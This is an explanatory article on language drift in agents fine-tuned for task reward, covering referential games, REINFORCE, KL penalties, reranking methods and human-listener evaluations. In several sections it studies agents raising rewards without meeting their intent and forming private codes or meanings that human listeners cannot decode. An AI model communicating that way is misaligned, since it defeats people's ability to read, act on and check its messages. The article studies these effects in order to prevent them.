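# Reranking and human-likeness rewards: keeping the messages of trained agents in natural language

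## What is language drift, and why does training for task success cause it?

Language drift is the movement of a trained agent's messages away from natural language, in form or in meaning. It appears when researchers take a model that already writes passable English and adjust its weights according to whether it succeeds at a task it can only solve by sending messages. The agent succeeds more often, but its grammar decays, familiar words take on new meanings, or ordinary-looking sentences carry information that only its training partner can extract. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, call this the expected result of optimising for a reward unrelated to language. They cite the negotiation agents of Mike Lewis and colleagues (2017), which quickly diverged from English once training for the task began. Drift is a serious defect in any agent whose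 messages a person has to read, act on or check.

### The referential game

Much of the research on drift uses a small cooperative game between a speaker, the agent that writes a message, and a listener, the agent or person who must act on it. In a referential game, both players see the same images, often just two, and only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a message about the target, and the listener tries to tell the target from the other image, the distractor. Brandizzi (2023), in the review *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, traces the game to the philosopher David Lewis, who described signalling games of this kind in 1969.

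Agents can win the game with very little language. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, started from networks that had no language. The speaker sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols with no prior meaning, and both players earned 1 if the listener pointed at the target and 0 otherwise. The images covered 463 everyday concepts such as cats, apples and cars. After 50,000 training games, every pair of agents won at least 99% of its test games, and the simpler of the two speaker designs used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things. That distinction cannot have been the whole code, because it would not show which of two animals was the target. Such codes may also contain low-level details of the picture. Brandizzi reports that when Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) later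 fed their trained agents images of pure noise, the agents kept winning. Their messages described these low-level details and had little to do with concepts like cats or apples.

Experiments on language drift start with a speaker that already has a language. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), the speaker starts out as an image-captioning network, and its messages are strings of English words. The images are 10,000 synthetic scenes in which characters called Mike and Jenny do things like sit by a fire or run into a bear, and each scene has about six captions written by people. The reward is 1 if the listener chooses correctly and −1 if it doesn't.

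### How a reward changes the messages

A captioning network writes one word at a time. Given an image $u$ and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of a whole message is the product of these word probabilities. Policy-gradient fine-tuning changes the weights of such a model, written $\theta$, so that messages which earned a high reward become more probable. The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After one game with message $m = m_1 \dots m_I$ and reward $r$, it changes the weights by

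$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{I} \log \pi_\theta(m_i \mid m_{<i}, u).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for each word given the words before it, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $b$ is a baseline, commonly a running average of past rewards. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make this particular message more probable. At each step, the model samples a message and the listener chooses. The update then makes that message more probable if the reward exceeds the baseline and less probable if it falls short. Williams proved that the average update never points against the slope of expected reward, and that with a single constant step size it is exactly proportional to that slope. The method needs only the reward and no knowledge of how the listener works, so it suits a game whose other player may be a person.

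This formula uses a single reward for the entire message. Suppose the speaker sends "mike mike hat" and the listener picks the right image. The same factor $(r-b)$ multiplies the terms for "hat" and the second "mike", even though the repetition didn't help the listener.

There is a more basic gap. Let $c(m)$ be the image that the listener picks on reading $m$, and $R$ the reward for that pick. The quantity that training raises is

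$$J(\theta) = \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid u)\, R(c(m)).$$

If "jenny is wearing a hat" and "hat jenny jenny" lead the listener to the same image, they have the same $R$. Moving probability from the first to the second does not change $J$, so the slope in that direction is zero and the update does not, on average, push the speaker back towards the grammatical version. When both agents are learning, the reward doesn't fix the meanings of words either. If the speaker and listener both swapped the words "tree" and "ground" throughout, every game would have the same outcome and reward as before.

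This argument shows that a task reward permits drift, but not that drift will happen. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a similar result for reasoning models and draws the same distinction. Several things make drift happen in practice. Sampling is noisy, so training reinforces odd messages that happen to succeed, and nothing later reverses the change. The same weights also hold both the model's grammar and its choice of what to mention, so an update that favours one successful message disturbs many others. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the drift of their fine-tuned speaker to this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Some departures from English may also earn more reward. A word like "the", for example, does little to help a listener tell two pictures apart, because it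 fits every picture.

The listener can also allow drift, because in many of these experiments it learns alongside the speaker. It is trained by supervised learning to make the correct answer more likely given the message, so it learns to decode any regularity in the messages, whether or not it is English. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker from scratch on the task reward alone, together with its listener. On difficult image pairs, in which the target and distractor resemble each other, the two agents succeeded 98% of the time. Human listeners who received the same speaker's messages scored 50%, the same as guessing. Training the listener on human captions and then freezing it removes much of the agents' freedom to invent their own code, but only to the extent that the listener reads messages the way people do.

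### Three kinds of drift and how to measure them

*Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency. In the experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues, one fine-tuned speaker described a scene with a tent as "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. Researchers measure this drift by computing the log probability $\log p(m)$ that a language model assigns to the message. The model has learned from text and doesn't see the image. A value closer to zero means the message is more ordinary English. The captioning network scored about −9 before any task training, and the speaker that produced the camping message scored −442. Some of that difference may come from length alone, because each extra word multiplies the message's probability by a number below one, so long messages tend to score lower than short ones even when both are good English.

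*Semantic drift* occurs when a message does not literally describe what it is about. Lee and colleagues, whose agents translated French into German by way of English messages, found that one model used "punk" for "child". The corresponding measure is $\log p(m \mid i)$, the log probability of the message under a language model that does see the target image $i$. In an invented example from the same paper, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion", but the agent sends "democracy is a political system". A model of general English does not penalize that sentence, while a model that sees the animals should give it a very low probability, so an evaluation needs both scores.

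Where human reference texts exist, overlap with them is another way to check for drift. Lazaridou and colleagues compare the single words and three-word sequences of a message with those in the human captions of the target. Work on translation uses BLEU, a standard score for the overlap of word sequences between a translation and a reference translation. Brandizzi lists BLEU and negative log-likelihood (the log probability with its sign reversed) among the usual measures of drift. Overlap measures meaning only roughly. In the elephant example, Lee and colleagues give "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as the message that has not drifted, yet it shares just two words with the intended one. Overlap works best when the references together mention nearly everything that is true of the image, in nearly every likely wording.

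*Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what the trained listener takes from a message and what a human takes from it, and it can occur even when messages are fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues, who introduced the term, demonstrated this with a speaker that could only choose among human captions of the target image. In one game it chose "Mike has a hat", which was equally true of both images, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The trained listener picked the right image because the two agents had settled on some additional meaning during training, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target image was darker.

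None of the scores above can detect this, because none of them takes the distractor into account. Lazaridou and colleagues use the difference between the success rates of the trained listener and human listeners as a proxy. When the reward adjusted only the component that chose among captions, people did slightly better than the trained listener, 92% against 88%. When the reward also adjusted both agents' image-processing networks, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. The captions were human-written in both cases, but the speaker chose different ones and the listener interpreted them differently. The proxy is imperfect because people also fail for reasons unrelated to private conventions, such as a vague caption. It also requires human players, so measuring it takes much more effort than computing a log probability.

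### KL divergence and the KL penalty

A common defence against drift is to keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model, that is, to the pretrained model as it was before any training on the task reward. Closeness here needs a definition, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over messages,

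$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_m P(m)\,\log\frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over messages drawn from $P$, of the log of how many times more probable each message is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit.

The divergence depends on which distribution is $P$ and which is $Q$, so a figure computed in one direction can't be used in place of the other. Imagine a base model that writes an ordinary caption 99.9% of the time and a garbled string 0.1% of the time, and a fine-tuned model that writes each of them half the time. With the fine-tuned model as $P$, the divergence is 2.76 (using natural logarithms). With the base model as $P$, it is 0.69. The first direction gives a large value when the fine-tuned model has begun to write things the base model almost never would, and the second when it has stopped writing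 things the base model often would. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as a divergence in the second direction, with the unknown distribution of human language as $P$ and the trained model as $Q$.

The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the training objective. In the form most common in fine-tuning, with $\pi_0$ for the base model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(m)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

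The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the base model. At zero the formula describes plain policy-gradient fine-tuning, and at very large values the model hardly moves. $J$ alone doesn't distinguish between messages that earn the same task reward. With the penalty, the objective favors keeping such messages in the proportions in which the base model produced them. But the penalty only measures how far the model's message probabilities are from the base model's, not how a listener interprets the messages. "Mike has a hat" is a likely caption, so the penalty does very little to discourage using it with a private meaning.

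### Two families of remedy, and two tests

The KL penalty is one of several methods that train the model on the task while adding a term to the reward. The added term may be a naturalness reward, which is any reward term for text that resembles natural language. It can be computed from the text's likelihood under a language model or from the output of a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell human text from model text. The added term may also be a listener reward, which the speaker earns when a listener model interprets the message correctly. Each of these terms supplies some of the pressure toward natural language that the task reward alone lacks. Because training pushes each term up, each also creates an opportunity for reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

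The other family of methods, reranking, leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps its grammar. Reranking draws several candidate messages from the model and chooses one using a separate score; best-of-$n$ always takes the highest-scoring of $n$ samples. The score can be fixed or learned, and it carries all the information about the task. The model can only send messages it could already have sampled, but this doesn't prevent every kind of drift. For example, the speaker that chose "Mike has a hat" was a reranker selecting from a list of human sentences.

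Evaluating any of these methods means checking whether a human still understands the messages and whether the task still succeeds. A message in good English can still fail at the task. Before training any agents, Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the game with each other for 50 rounds in each of two conditions, using existing human captions. On difficult pairs, the listener found the target 81% of the time when the speaker could not see the distractor and so picked a caption at random, and 97% of the time when the speaker could see it and picked the caption that told the two images apart. In a referential game with a human listener, the success rate reflects both understanding and task success, because the person has to understand the message to choose correctly. Negotiation and translation need separate measurements, since a pair of agents can close a deal or produce good German through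 messages that no English speaker could follow.

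## How does choosing among a pretrained model's candidates steer a message?

An image-captioning network trained on human captions can write an acceptable sentence about a picture. But in a referential game it has no information about the distractor, so it may well write a sentence that fits both pictures. Reranking adds a separate component, the selector, which compares the network's candidate captions with both pictures.

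### What to say and how to say it

Lazaridou and colleagues describe this as a division between "how" to say something, which the captioner has learned from human captions, and "what" to say, which the selector learns from the task reward. Older text-generation systems similarly separated planning the content from putting it into words. The division isn't perfectly clean, because the selector can only choose from the content in the captioner's candidates. If none of them mentions the hat, the message can't mention it either.

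A separate selector is also useful for a practical reason. The captioner takes one image as input, and it is not obvious how to feed a second image into weights trained on one. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore gave their fine-tuned speaker only the target image, so the distractor could influence it only through the reward. For a given target, this speaker's message probabilities are the same whatever the distractor shows. At best, it can learn which kinds of detail distinguish images on average. A new selector can be designed to take both images, so it can choose differently for each pair.

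### The algorithm

1. Draw $n$ candidate sentences from the frozen captioner, given the target image. Lazaridou and colleagues drew 20.
2. Give each candidate a task score, which depends on both images and on which of them is the target.
3. Combine the task score with the probability that the captioner assigns to the candidate.
4. Send the candidate with the highest combined score, or draw one at random in proportion to the scores.

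Sampling candidates from the captioner first makes the search feasible by narrowing it to sentences that people might write about the target. With the captioner's vocabulary of 2,685 words and a limit of 25 words, there are more than $10^{85}$ possible strings. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, point out that a listener's score for a whole description doesn't break down into scores for its words, so there is no efficient exact search for the best string.

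Both versions of the last step are in use. The selector in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026) always returns the utterance that best separates the target from the alternatives, though according to the paper it could return a probability for each utterance instead. A selector that learns from rewards needs the random version during training, because it has to try different candidates to find out which ones work.

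### Three ways to score a candidate

$u_t$ is the target image, $u_d$ is the distractor, $u$ is the pair, $t$ is the target's position in the pair, and $s$ is a candidate sentence.

The simplest score is task value alone. If a listener model is available, this can be $p(t \mid s,u)$, the probability that the listener picks the target after reading $s$. The captioner then supplies the candidate sentences but has no further influence on which one is chosen.

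A product of experts multiplies two probability distributions over the candidates:

$$\pi(s \mid u,t) \;\propto\; p(s \mid u,t)^a \; p(s \mid u_t)^b.$$

Here $p(s \mid u,t)$ is a learned preference among the candidates, given both images, and $p(s \mid u_t)$ is the captioner's probability, rescaled to sum to one over the candidates. The exponents $a$ and $b$ set how much each factor counts. If either factor is close to zero, so is the product, unless that factor's exponent is very small. Lazaridou and colleagues kept $a$ at 1 and tried $b$ at 0 and 1. With $b$ at 0, the captioner's probability drops out, leaving only task value.

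The noisy channel starts from Bayes' rule, which gives

$$p(s \mid u,t) = \frac{p(t \mid s,u)\,p(s \mid u)}{p(t \mid u)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. Lazaridou and colleagues also replace $p(s \mid u)$ with the captioner's probability, which leaves

$$\pi(s \mid u,t) \;\propto\; p(t \mid s,u)\; p(s \mid u_t).$$

The factor $p(t \mid s,u)$ is the speaker's own model of its listener. The captioner's probability acts as a prior, which is the sentence's probability before considering the listener. Strictly, Bayes' rule requires a prior that doesn't depend on which image is the target, so using the captioner's probability is an approximation. It helps because it favours sentences that describe the target. The listener factor then favours those that describe the target better than they describe the distractor.

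The product of experts and the noisy channel both use the captioner's probability but differ in the task factor. In both, Lazaridou and colleagues' selector represents a candidate by its words, ignoring their order. The product of experts merges the two images into one vector, measures how well each candidate matches it, and converts the results into probabilities across the candidates. The noisy channel matches a candidate with each image separately and converts the results into probabilities across the images. A candidate that fits both images equally well therefore gets a listener score of 0.5, regardless of the other candidates.

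Because of this difference in structure, the product of experts can learn any preference that has earned reward, such as mentioning Mike whenever the target is the darker picture. The noisy channel can also learn private conventions, because it too learns its word representations from the reward, but only by matching the words more closely to one of the images.

### An example with four captions

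Suppose the captioner has produced three captions for a target picture, and a listener model has scored each against a distractor. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Captioner's probability (prior) | Listener score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny is by the tent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Jenny is wearing a hat | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Mike and Jenny are camping | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 |

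The prior alone selects "Jenny is by the tent", the most ordinary caption for the picture. But the tent is in both pictures, so the listener can only guess. The noisy channel selects "Jenny is wearing a hat", because its much better listener score outweighs its lower prior. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.645, gives the captions probabilities of 39%, 44% and 17%.

In this case the listener score alone would also have selected the hat caption. The prior matters once a bad candidate appears. Suppose the candidates also include "hat jenny hat", with a prior of 0.001 and a listener score of 0.99 (the other priors shrink very slightly to make room). Selecting by listener score alone would now send "hat jenny hat", because the hat caption scores only 0.95. The noisy-channel product still selects the hat caption, because the product for "hat jenny hat" is about 0.001, nearly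 300 times smaller.

A string with a probability of 0.001 appears in about 2% of draws of 20 candidates and about 63% of draws of 1,000. A captioner can produce many garbled strings, so the chance of drawing at least one of them is higher than the chance of drawing any particular one. Including the prior in the selector's score therefore becomes more important as the number of candidates grows.

### Training the selector when sentences are the actions

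The selector learns its listener score only from the reward after each game, because Lazaridou and colleagues assumed that the speaker has no access to the listener's workings, since the listener may one day be a person. Its weights, $\phi$, change by the same REINFORCE rule that fine-tunes a captioner, with the log probability of the chosen sentence, $\log \pi_\phi(s \mid u,t)$, in place of the sum over words. Each game therefore involves one choice from 20 candidate sentences instead of a series of choices from 2,685 words, and the reward applies to exactly that choice. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the large number of word choices may have made learning harder for their fine-tuned speaker.

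For the noisy channel, one can work out what the update does. The captioner's probability doesn't depend on $\phi$, so its own gradient is zero, and

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(s \mid u,t) = \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(t \mid s,u) \;-\; \sum_{s'} \pi_\phi(s' \mid u,t)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(t \mid s',u).$$

After a successful game, the update raises the estimated chance that the listener will understand the sentence just sent. Although the game gave no evidence about the other candidates, the update also lowers their estimates, most strongly for those the selector was most likely to choose. These errors tend to cancel out over many games, and the selector builds a model of its listener from wins and losses.

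These updates don't change the captioner's weights. After a million games it assigns every sentence the same probability as it did before the first one, so the new training can't overwrite its grammar. The selector can still learn to favor odd samples or use ordinary captions with a private meaning. Even so, Lazaridou and colleagues' rerankers did better with human listeners than their fine-tuned speakers.

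### The Rational Speech Acts model

The noisy-channel score is close to a formula that cognitive scientists devised to describe people. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed that speakers choose words that are informative in context, and that listeners use Bayes' rule to work back from the word to what the speaker meant. This became the Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA. In the general form given by Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, the speaker chooses an utterance $s$ to convey $t$ with probability

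$$P_S(s \mid t) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{\mathrm{Lit}}(t \mid s) - C(s)]\big).$$

$P_{\mathrm{Lit}}$ describes a literal listener, who knows only which utterances are true of which things. $C(s)$ is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and $\alpha$ (not a step size here) sets how strongly the speaker favors the best option.

Goodman and Frank illustrate this with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. A speaker who wants to refer to the face with both can say "hat" or "glasses". A literal listener picks the right face with probability 1 after hearing "hat" and 0.5 after hearing "glasses". With no costs and $\alpha = 1$, the speaker says "hat" two-thirds of the time. With $\alpha = 4$, this rises to 94%.

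If $\alpha$ is 1 and the cost of a sentence is $-\log p(s \mid u_t)$, so that sentences less probable under the captioner have a higher cost, the formula becomes $P_{\mathrm{Lit}}(t \mid s)\,p(s \mid u_t)$, which is the noisy channel. The remaining difference is that RSA uses a fixed listener, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues learn one from the reward.

Frank and Goodman tested their version by asking people to bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, or which object a speaker meant by a word. Average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when they left out the easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100. The test gave people very few words to choose from. In freer conditions, people often say more than they need to, as Goodman and Frank acknowledge in their review.

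*Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (Monroe and Potts, 2015) gives the example of someone described as "the man with the long beard and sweater" when the beard alone would identify him. Without a suitable cost term, RSA doesn't explain the extra words. It also needed a hand-written dictionary of what each message is true of, which Monroe and Potts replaced with weights learned from human descriptions. In a small demonstration, their trained speaker kept mentioning that the target was a person, as the people in its training examples had done, while still avoiding ambiguity. A captioner's prior brings in such human habits on a much larger scale.

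### Andreas and Klein's speaker

Earlier systems already had speakers that reasoned about listeners. *Colors in Context* (2017) traces them back to Golland and colleagues (2010), whose speaker described locations in a virtual world, and counts among them a robot that asked people for help. Andreas and Klein combined this reasoning with neural networks that could produce unrestricted sentences. They used the cartoon scenes that Lazaridou and colleagues later used, but gave their models lists of the objects and actions in a scene rather than its pixels.

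They trained two simple models on ordinary captions. The literal speaker learned to reproduce the caption of a single scene. The literal listener learned to match a caption with its scene rather than with another scene drawn at random. Neither model saw an example of anyone choosing words to rule out a distractor. To produce a message, Andreas and Klein drew samples from the literal speaker and kept the one with the highest value of

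$$p_{\mathrm{speaker}}(s \mid u_t)^{\lambda}\; p_{\mathrm{listener}}(t \mid s,u)^{1-\lambda}.$$

They included the speaker's probability because they expected trouble from optimising against an imperfect listener. Neural classifiers are known to give confident answers to strange inputs, so a search for the highest listener score might find strings that don't resemble human language.

People recruited online then played the listener. They chose the right scene 81% of the time when each message was selected from 100 samples, compared with 64% for unselected captions from the literal speaker and 69% for captions from a rival network trained to write contrastive descriptions. On hard pairs, which differed in exactly one object, the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%. Guessing gives 50%, so the literal speaker's unselected captions barely helped on hard pairs. Reranking made the same speaker's captions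 considerably more useful, but listeners still chose the wrong scene for nearly a third of these pairs.

The success rate rose with the number of candidates. On development scenes it was 66% with one sample (no selection), 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

Drawing 100 samples for every message is slow, so Andreas and Klein also trained a new network to look at both scenes and directly produce the messages that their reranker had chosen. It succeeded in 69% of games, compared with 83% for the reranker and 66% for the literal speaker, and its gain over the literal speaker wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that the network may have been too shallow, or that its training pairs, which were drawn at random and mostly easy to tell apart, may have included too few cases where the choice of words mattered.

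### How much weight the prior needs

To set $\lambda$, Andreas and Klein collected human ratings of fluency and success for 1,000 sampled captions and calculated which captions would have been chosen at each setting. With $\lambda$ at 0, captions were the most informative but somewhat disfluent, such as "a hamburger on the ground". At 0.1, the caption for the same pair was "mike is holding the burger". At 0.2, it was "the airplane is in the sky", which is fluent but more generic. They chose 0.02, which gave an average fluency of 4.8 out of 5, the same as for the literal speaker, with little loss of success.

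A weight of 2% is enough, probably because the probabilities of whole sentences differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while the listener scores of reasonable captions mostly lie between 0.5 and 1. In the invented example, $\lambda = 0.02$ gives the hat caption a score of 0.93 and "hat jenny hat" a score of 0.86. Any weight between about 0.01 and 0.55 would select the hat caption, so the exact setting matters little in this example.

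Other systems are less forgiving. Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, compared several ways of describing one photograph so that a person could find it among ten similar ones. Their methods rerank unfinished captions as the captioner extends them word by word, so the result can end up much further from ordinary captions than a choice among finished samples would. (This also made their own method more effective. A separate listener model found the target 77.3% of the time, against 65.4% when they reranked finished captions.)

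One older method in the comparison favours words that are probable for the target and improbable for the distractors. When Fried and colleagues set its weight to maximise the success of the separate listener model, that model found the target 77.5% of the time, but people found it only 54.0% of the time. When they set the weight to keep the captions more fluent, the model's success fell to 73.2% and people's rose to 63.7%. Part of the method's earlier gain with the model came from captions that confused people.

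Their own method takes its listener score from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, rather than from the captioner. It held up better when they maximised the model's success. People found the target 65.7% of the time, up from 48.7% with the plain captioner, although fluency fell from 4.80 to 4.07.

In some tasks the prior hardly matters. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2018) applies the procedure in reverse, to an agent that follows written directions. A follower model proposes routes, and a speaker model scores how well each route explains the directions. Leaving the prior (the follower's own probabilities) out of the scoring made little difference. The output is a route, not text, so selection can't make it ungrammatical.

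The same formula still helps with much larger language models. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests it on a party game in which the speaker gives a short clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold. One language model, Qwen3 32B, proposed 32 clues and, as the listener, scored them. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) finds that how well a model judges an item often does little to predict how well it answers the same item, so the listener score can add information even when the same model proposed the clues.

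In the clue game, reranking reduced people's average error in guessing the numbers from 15.5 points with the model's direct clues to 11.9. The error was lower still, at 9.0, with clues written by people. When Qwen3 32B itself was the judge, the reranked clues appeared to beat the human ones, with an error of 7.7 against 9.9.

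## Does reranking beat policy-gradient fine-tuning with human listeners?

Reranking beat policy-gradient fine-tuning in what appears to be the only direct comparison. Lazaridou and colleagues adapted one captioning network to the referential game in several ways and then had people play the listener. On difficult pairs of images, people found the target 86% of the time with the best reranker, 78% with the original captioner, which had no task training, and 69% with a speaker fine-tuned under a KL penalty. Fine-tuning had therefore made the captions less useful to people. The reason is less clear, because the rerankers saw the distractor and the fine-tuned speaker didn't, and several later fine-tuned speakers have done better with human listeners than their base models.

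### The speakers

Lazaridou and colleagues used 80% of the 10,000 cartoon scenes for training and 10% for choosing settings. From the remaining scenes they built an easy set and a difficult set of 1,000 pairs each, based on how similar the two images in a pair were. They preferred cartoons to photographs because captions of photographs often repeat one prominent aspect of the picture. Captions of the cartoon scenes mention many different things, so a speaker can choose what to describe.

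The base model was small even for 2020. A ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, turned the picture into a vector, and a one-layer LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, turned the vector into a caption. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this captioner in two modes without any reward. Greedy captioning takes the most probable word at every step. The other mode samples 20 captions and keeps the most probable one. It is a useful control for the rerankers because it also chooses among 20 candidates, but without using the listener.

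They then brought in the game reward in three ways:

- **Policy-gradient fine-tuning.** They trained the captioner first and then updated its weights with REINFORCE, once with a KL penalty and once without.
- **Multi-task training.** They trained one network on the captions and the game reward at the same time, so that the captions kept pulling it back towards English. They tried weights of 0.1 and 1 on the captioning part.
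- **Reranking.** They froze the captioner and trained a selector to choose among 20 of its samples. The selector was either a noisy channel or a product of experts, and the product of experts came with and without the captioner's probability as a prior.

The comparison also includes the speaker trained on the reward alone, without captions. Researchers call its messages an emergent code.

Lazaridou and colleagues paired every speaker that used the reward with its own listener and trained the two together. They measured how often this listener found the target, and collected 400 human judgements for each speaker.

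### Success with the training partner and with people

On easy pairs, the co-trained listeners succeeded at least 91% of the time with every speaker, so it is hard to compare the speakers on those pairs. The human results are all for difficult pairs.

| Speaker (difficult pairs) | Co-trained listener | Human listeners | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent code | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| Captioner, greedy | 77% | 78% | −1 |
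| Captioner, most probable of 20 | 78% | 77% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 23 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 1 | 90% | 69% | 21 |
| Product of experts, no prior | 92% | 81% | 11 |
| Product of experts, with prior | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −3 |

In this experiment, a speaker's success on the trained reward, measured with the co-trained listener, was almost no guide to its success with people. Someone choosing by that reward would pick the emergent code or, for something like English, the multi-task speaker that scored 94%. But people could only guess at the emergent code, and they did worse with that multi-task speaker than with the plain captioner. The noisy channel was the best speaker for people but ranked only sixth of the ten with the co-trained listeners.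 The rank correlation between the two columns works out at about −0.2, or about 0.1 without the emergent code.

The last column is the proxy for pragmatic drift described earlier. Among the speakers that learned from the reward, only the noisy channel did at least as well with people as with its own partner. This fits its design, which leaves less room for private conventions than the product of experts does.

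Among the speakers that generated their own captions, Lazaridou and colleagues also marked only the noisy channel as significantly better than greedy captioning (p < 0.005). The product of experts without a prior was three points ahead, which could easily be chance, because a success rate from 400 judgements has a standard error of about two points. By the same rough calculation, which treats the judgements as independent, the 16-point deficit of plain fine-tuning is very unlikely to be chance. The nine-point deficit with the KL penalty is about three standard errors of the difference, so it is also unlikely to be chance alone.

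The fine-tuned speaker with the KL penalty earned hardly any extra reward, so it didn't trade clarity for reward. It succeeded with its own partner 79% of the time, two points above greedy captioning. The multi-task speakers, which also wrote word by word from the same vocabulary, reached 90% and 94% with co-trained listeners, so the KL-penalized speaker was probably a weak example of fine-tuning. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the multi-task speakers did better because learning to caption at the same time made the reward easier to learn from.

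They also ran the rerankers on the human captions of each target, to see what a perfect captioner would add. Success with people rose from 86% to 88% for the noisy channel, and to 93% for the product of experts (the paper gives 92% elsewhere for what seems to be the same speaker). For comparison, people scored 81% with a random human caption and 87% with the human caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. The noisy channel therefore did nearly as well with the captioner's samples as with human captions. The product of experts gained far more from the human captions, perhaps because there were no strange samples for it to pick.

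### What happened to the English

The table below gives drift scores and sample messages to show what the human listeners were reading. All the messages describe the same target. The second and third columns are the log probabilities used to measure structural and semantic drift. The fourth is the share of three-word sequences that also occur in the human captions.

| Speaker | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m \mid i)$ | Three-word overlap | Sample message |
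|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, greedy | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.30 | mike is wearing a hat |
| Fine-tuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.00 | it is camping camping […] camping |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.22 | mike is sitting on the tent |
| Multi-task, weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.18 | mike is jenny on the the tent |
| Multi-task, weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.18 | mike is sitting on the ground |
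| Product of experts, no prior | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.24 | the tent is in the tree |
| Product of experts, with prior | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.30 | mike and jenny are sitting on the ground |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.30 | jenny is wearing a funny hat |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed the grammar. The score of −442 is too low to be explained by length alone, because the captioner was limited to 25 words, and a model that gave all 2,685 vocabulary words equal probability would score any 25-word string at about −197. The language model assigned the repeated "camping" a much lower probability than that.

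The KL penalty repaired most of this damage. "Mike is sitting on the tent" is a good English sentence, but "on" is wrong. The messages of the multi-task speaker with the lower captioning weight shared more single words with the human captions than greedy captions did (0.78 against 0.73) but fewer three-word sequences, which suggests that it used the right words in the wrong order, as in its sample message.

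The rerankers stayed close to the captioner on every measure, but they still made mistakes. The product of experts produced "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground. This is semantic drift, even though the speaker's captioner never changed. The captioner must have occasionally generated this sentence by accident, and the reward trained the selector to prefer it. The plain captioner also made a mistake, putting the hat on the wrong child.

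Fluency alone doesn't explain which speakers people understood. People succeeded 69% of the time with the multi-task speaker with the higher captioning weight and 86% with the noisy channel, though the two were almost equally fluent (−10.68 and −10.02). The product of experts with the prior was the most fluent of the trained speakers, but people did no better with it than with greedy captions. A message can also be less probable because it is more specific. Adding "funny" to "hat" makes the sentence rarer but possibly more useful.

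The score that takes the image into account separates these two speakers better, at −10.64 for the multi-task speaker and −8.59 for the noisy channel. But Lazaridou and colleagues point out that this score favours the rerankers, because the candidates being reranked come from an image captioner.

### How much the distractor explains

The rerankers received both images, while the fine-tuned speaker received only the target, so part of the rerankers' advantage may come from the extra information and not from how they were trained.

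The greedy captioner helps to separate the two explanations, because it also saw only the target. The noisy channel scored 17 points higher than fine-tuning with the KL penalty. Nine of those points are the gap between the greedy captioner and the fine-tuned speaker, which missing information can't explain because neither saw the distractor. The other eight are the noisy channel's lead over the greedy captioner, and access to the distractor could explain all of them. Plain fine-tuning scored 16 points below the greedy captioner.

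There is some evidence that information about the distractor helps even without reranking. Andreas and Klein, who used the same cartoon scenes, also trained a speaker to caption a scene from a list of only the objects that were in the target but not in the distractor. This speaker did no reranking. People chose correctly 78% of the time with it, compared with 66% for the ordinary captioner and 83% for the reranker. On hard pairs, the figures were 69%, 54% and 73%. The speaker thus achieved most of the reranker's gain over the ordinary captioner.

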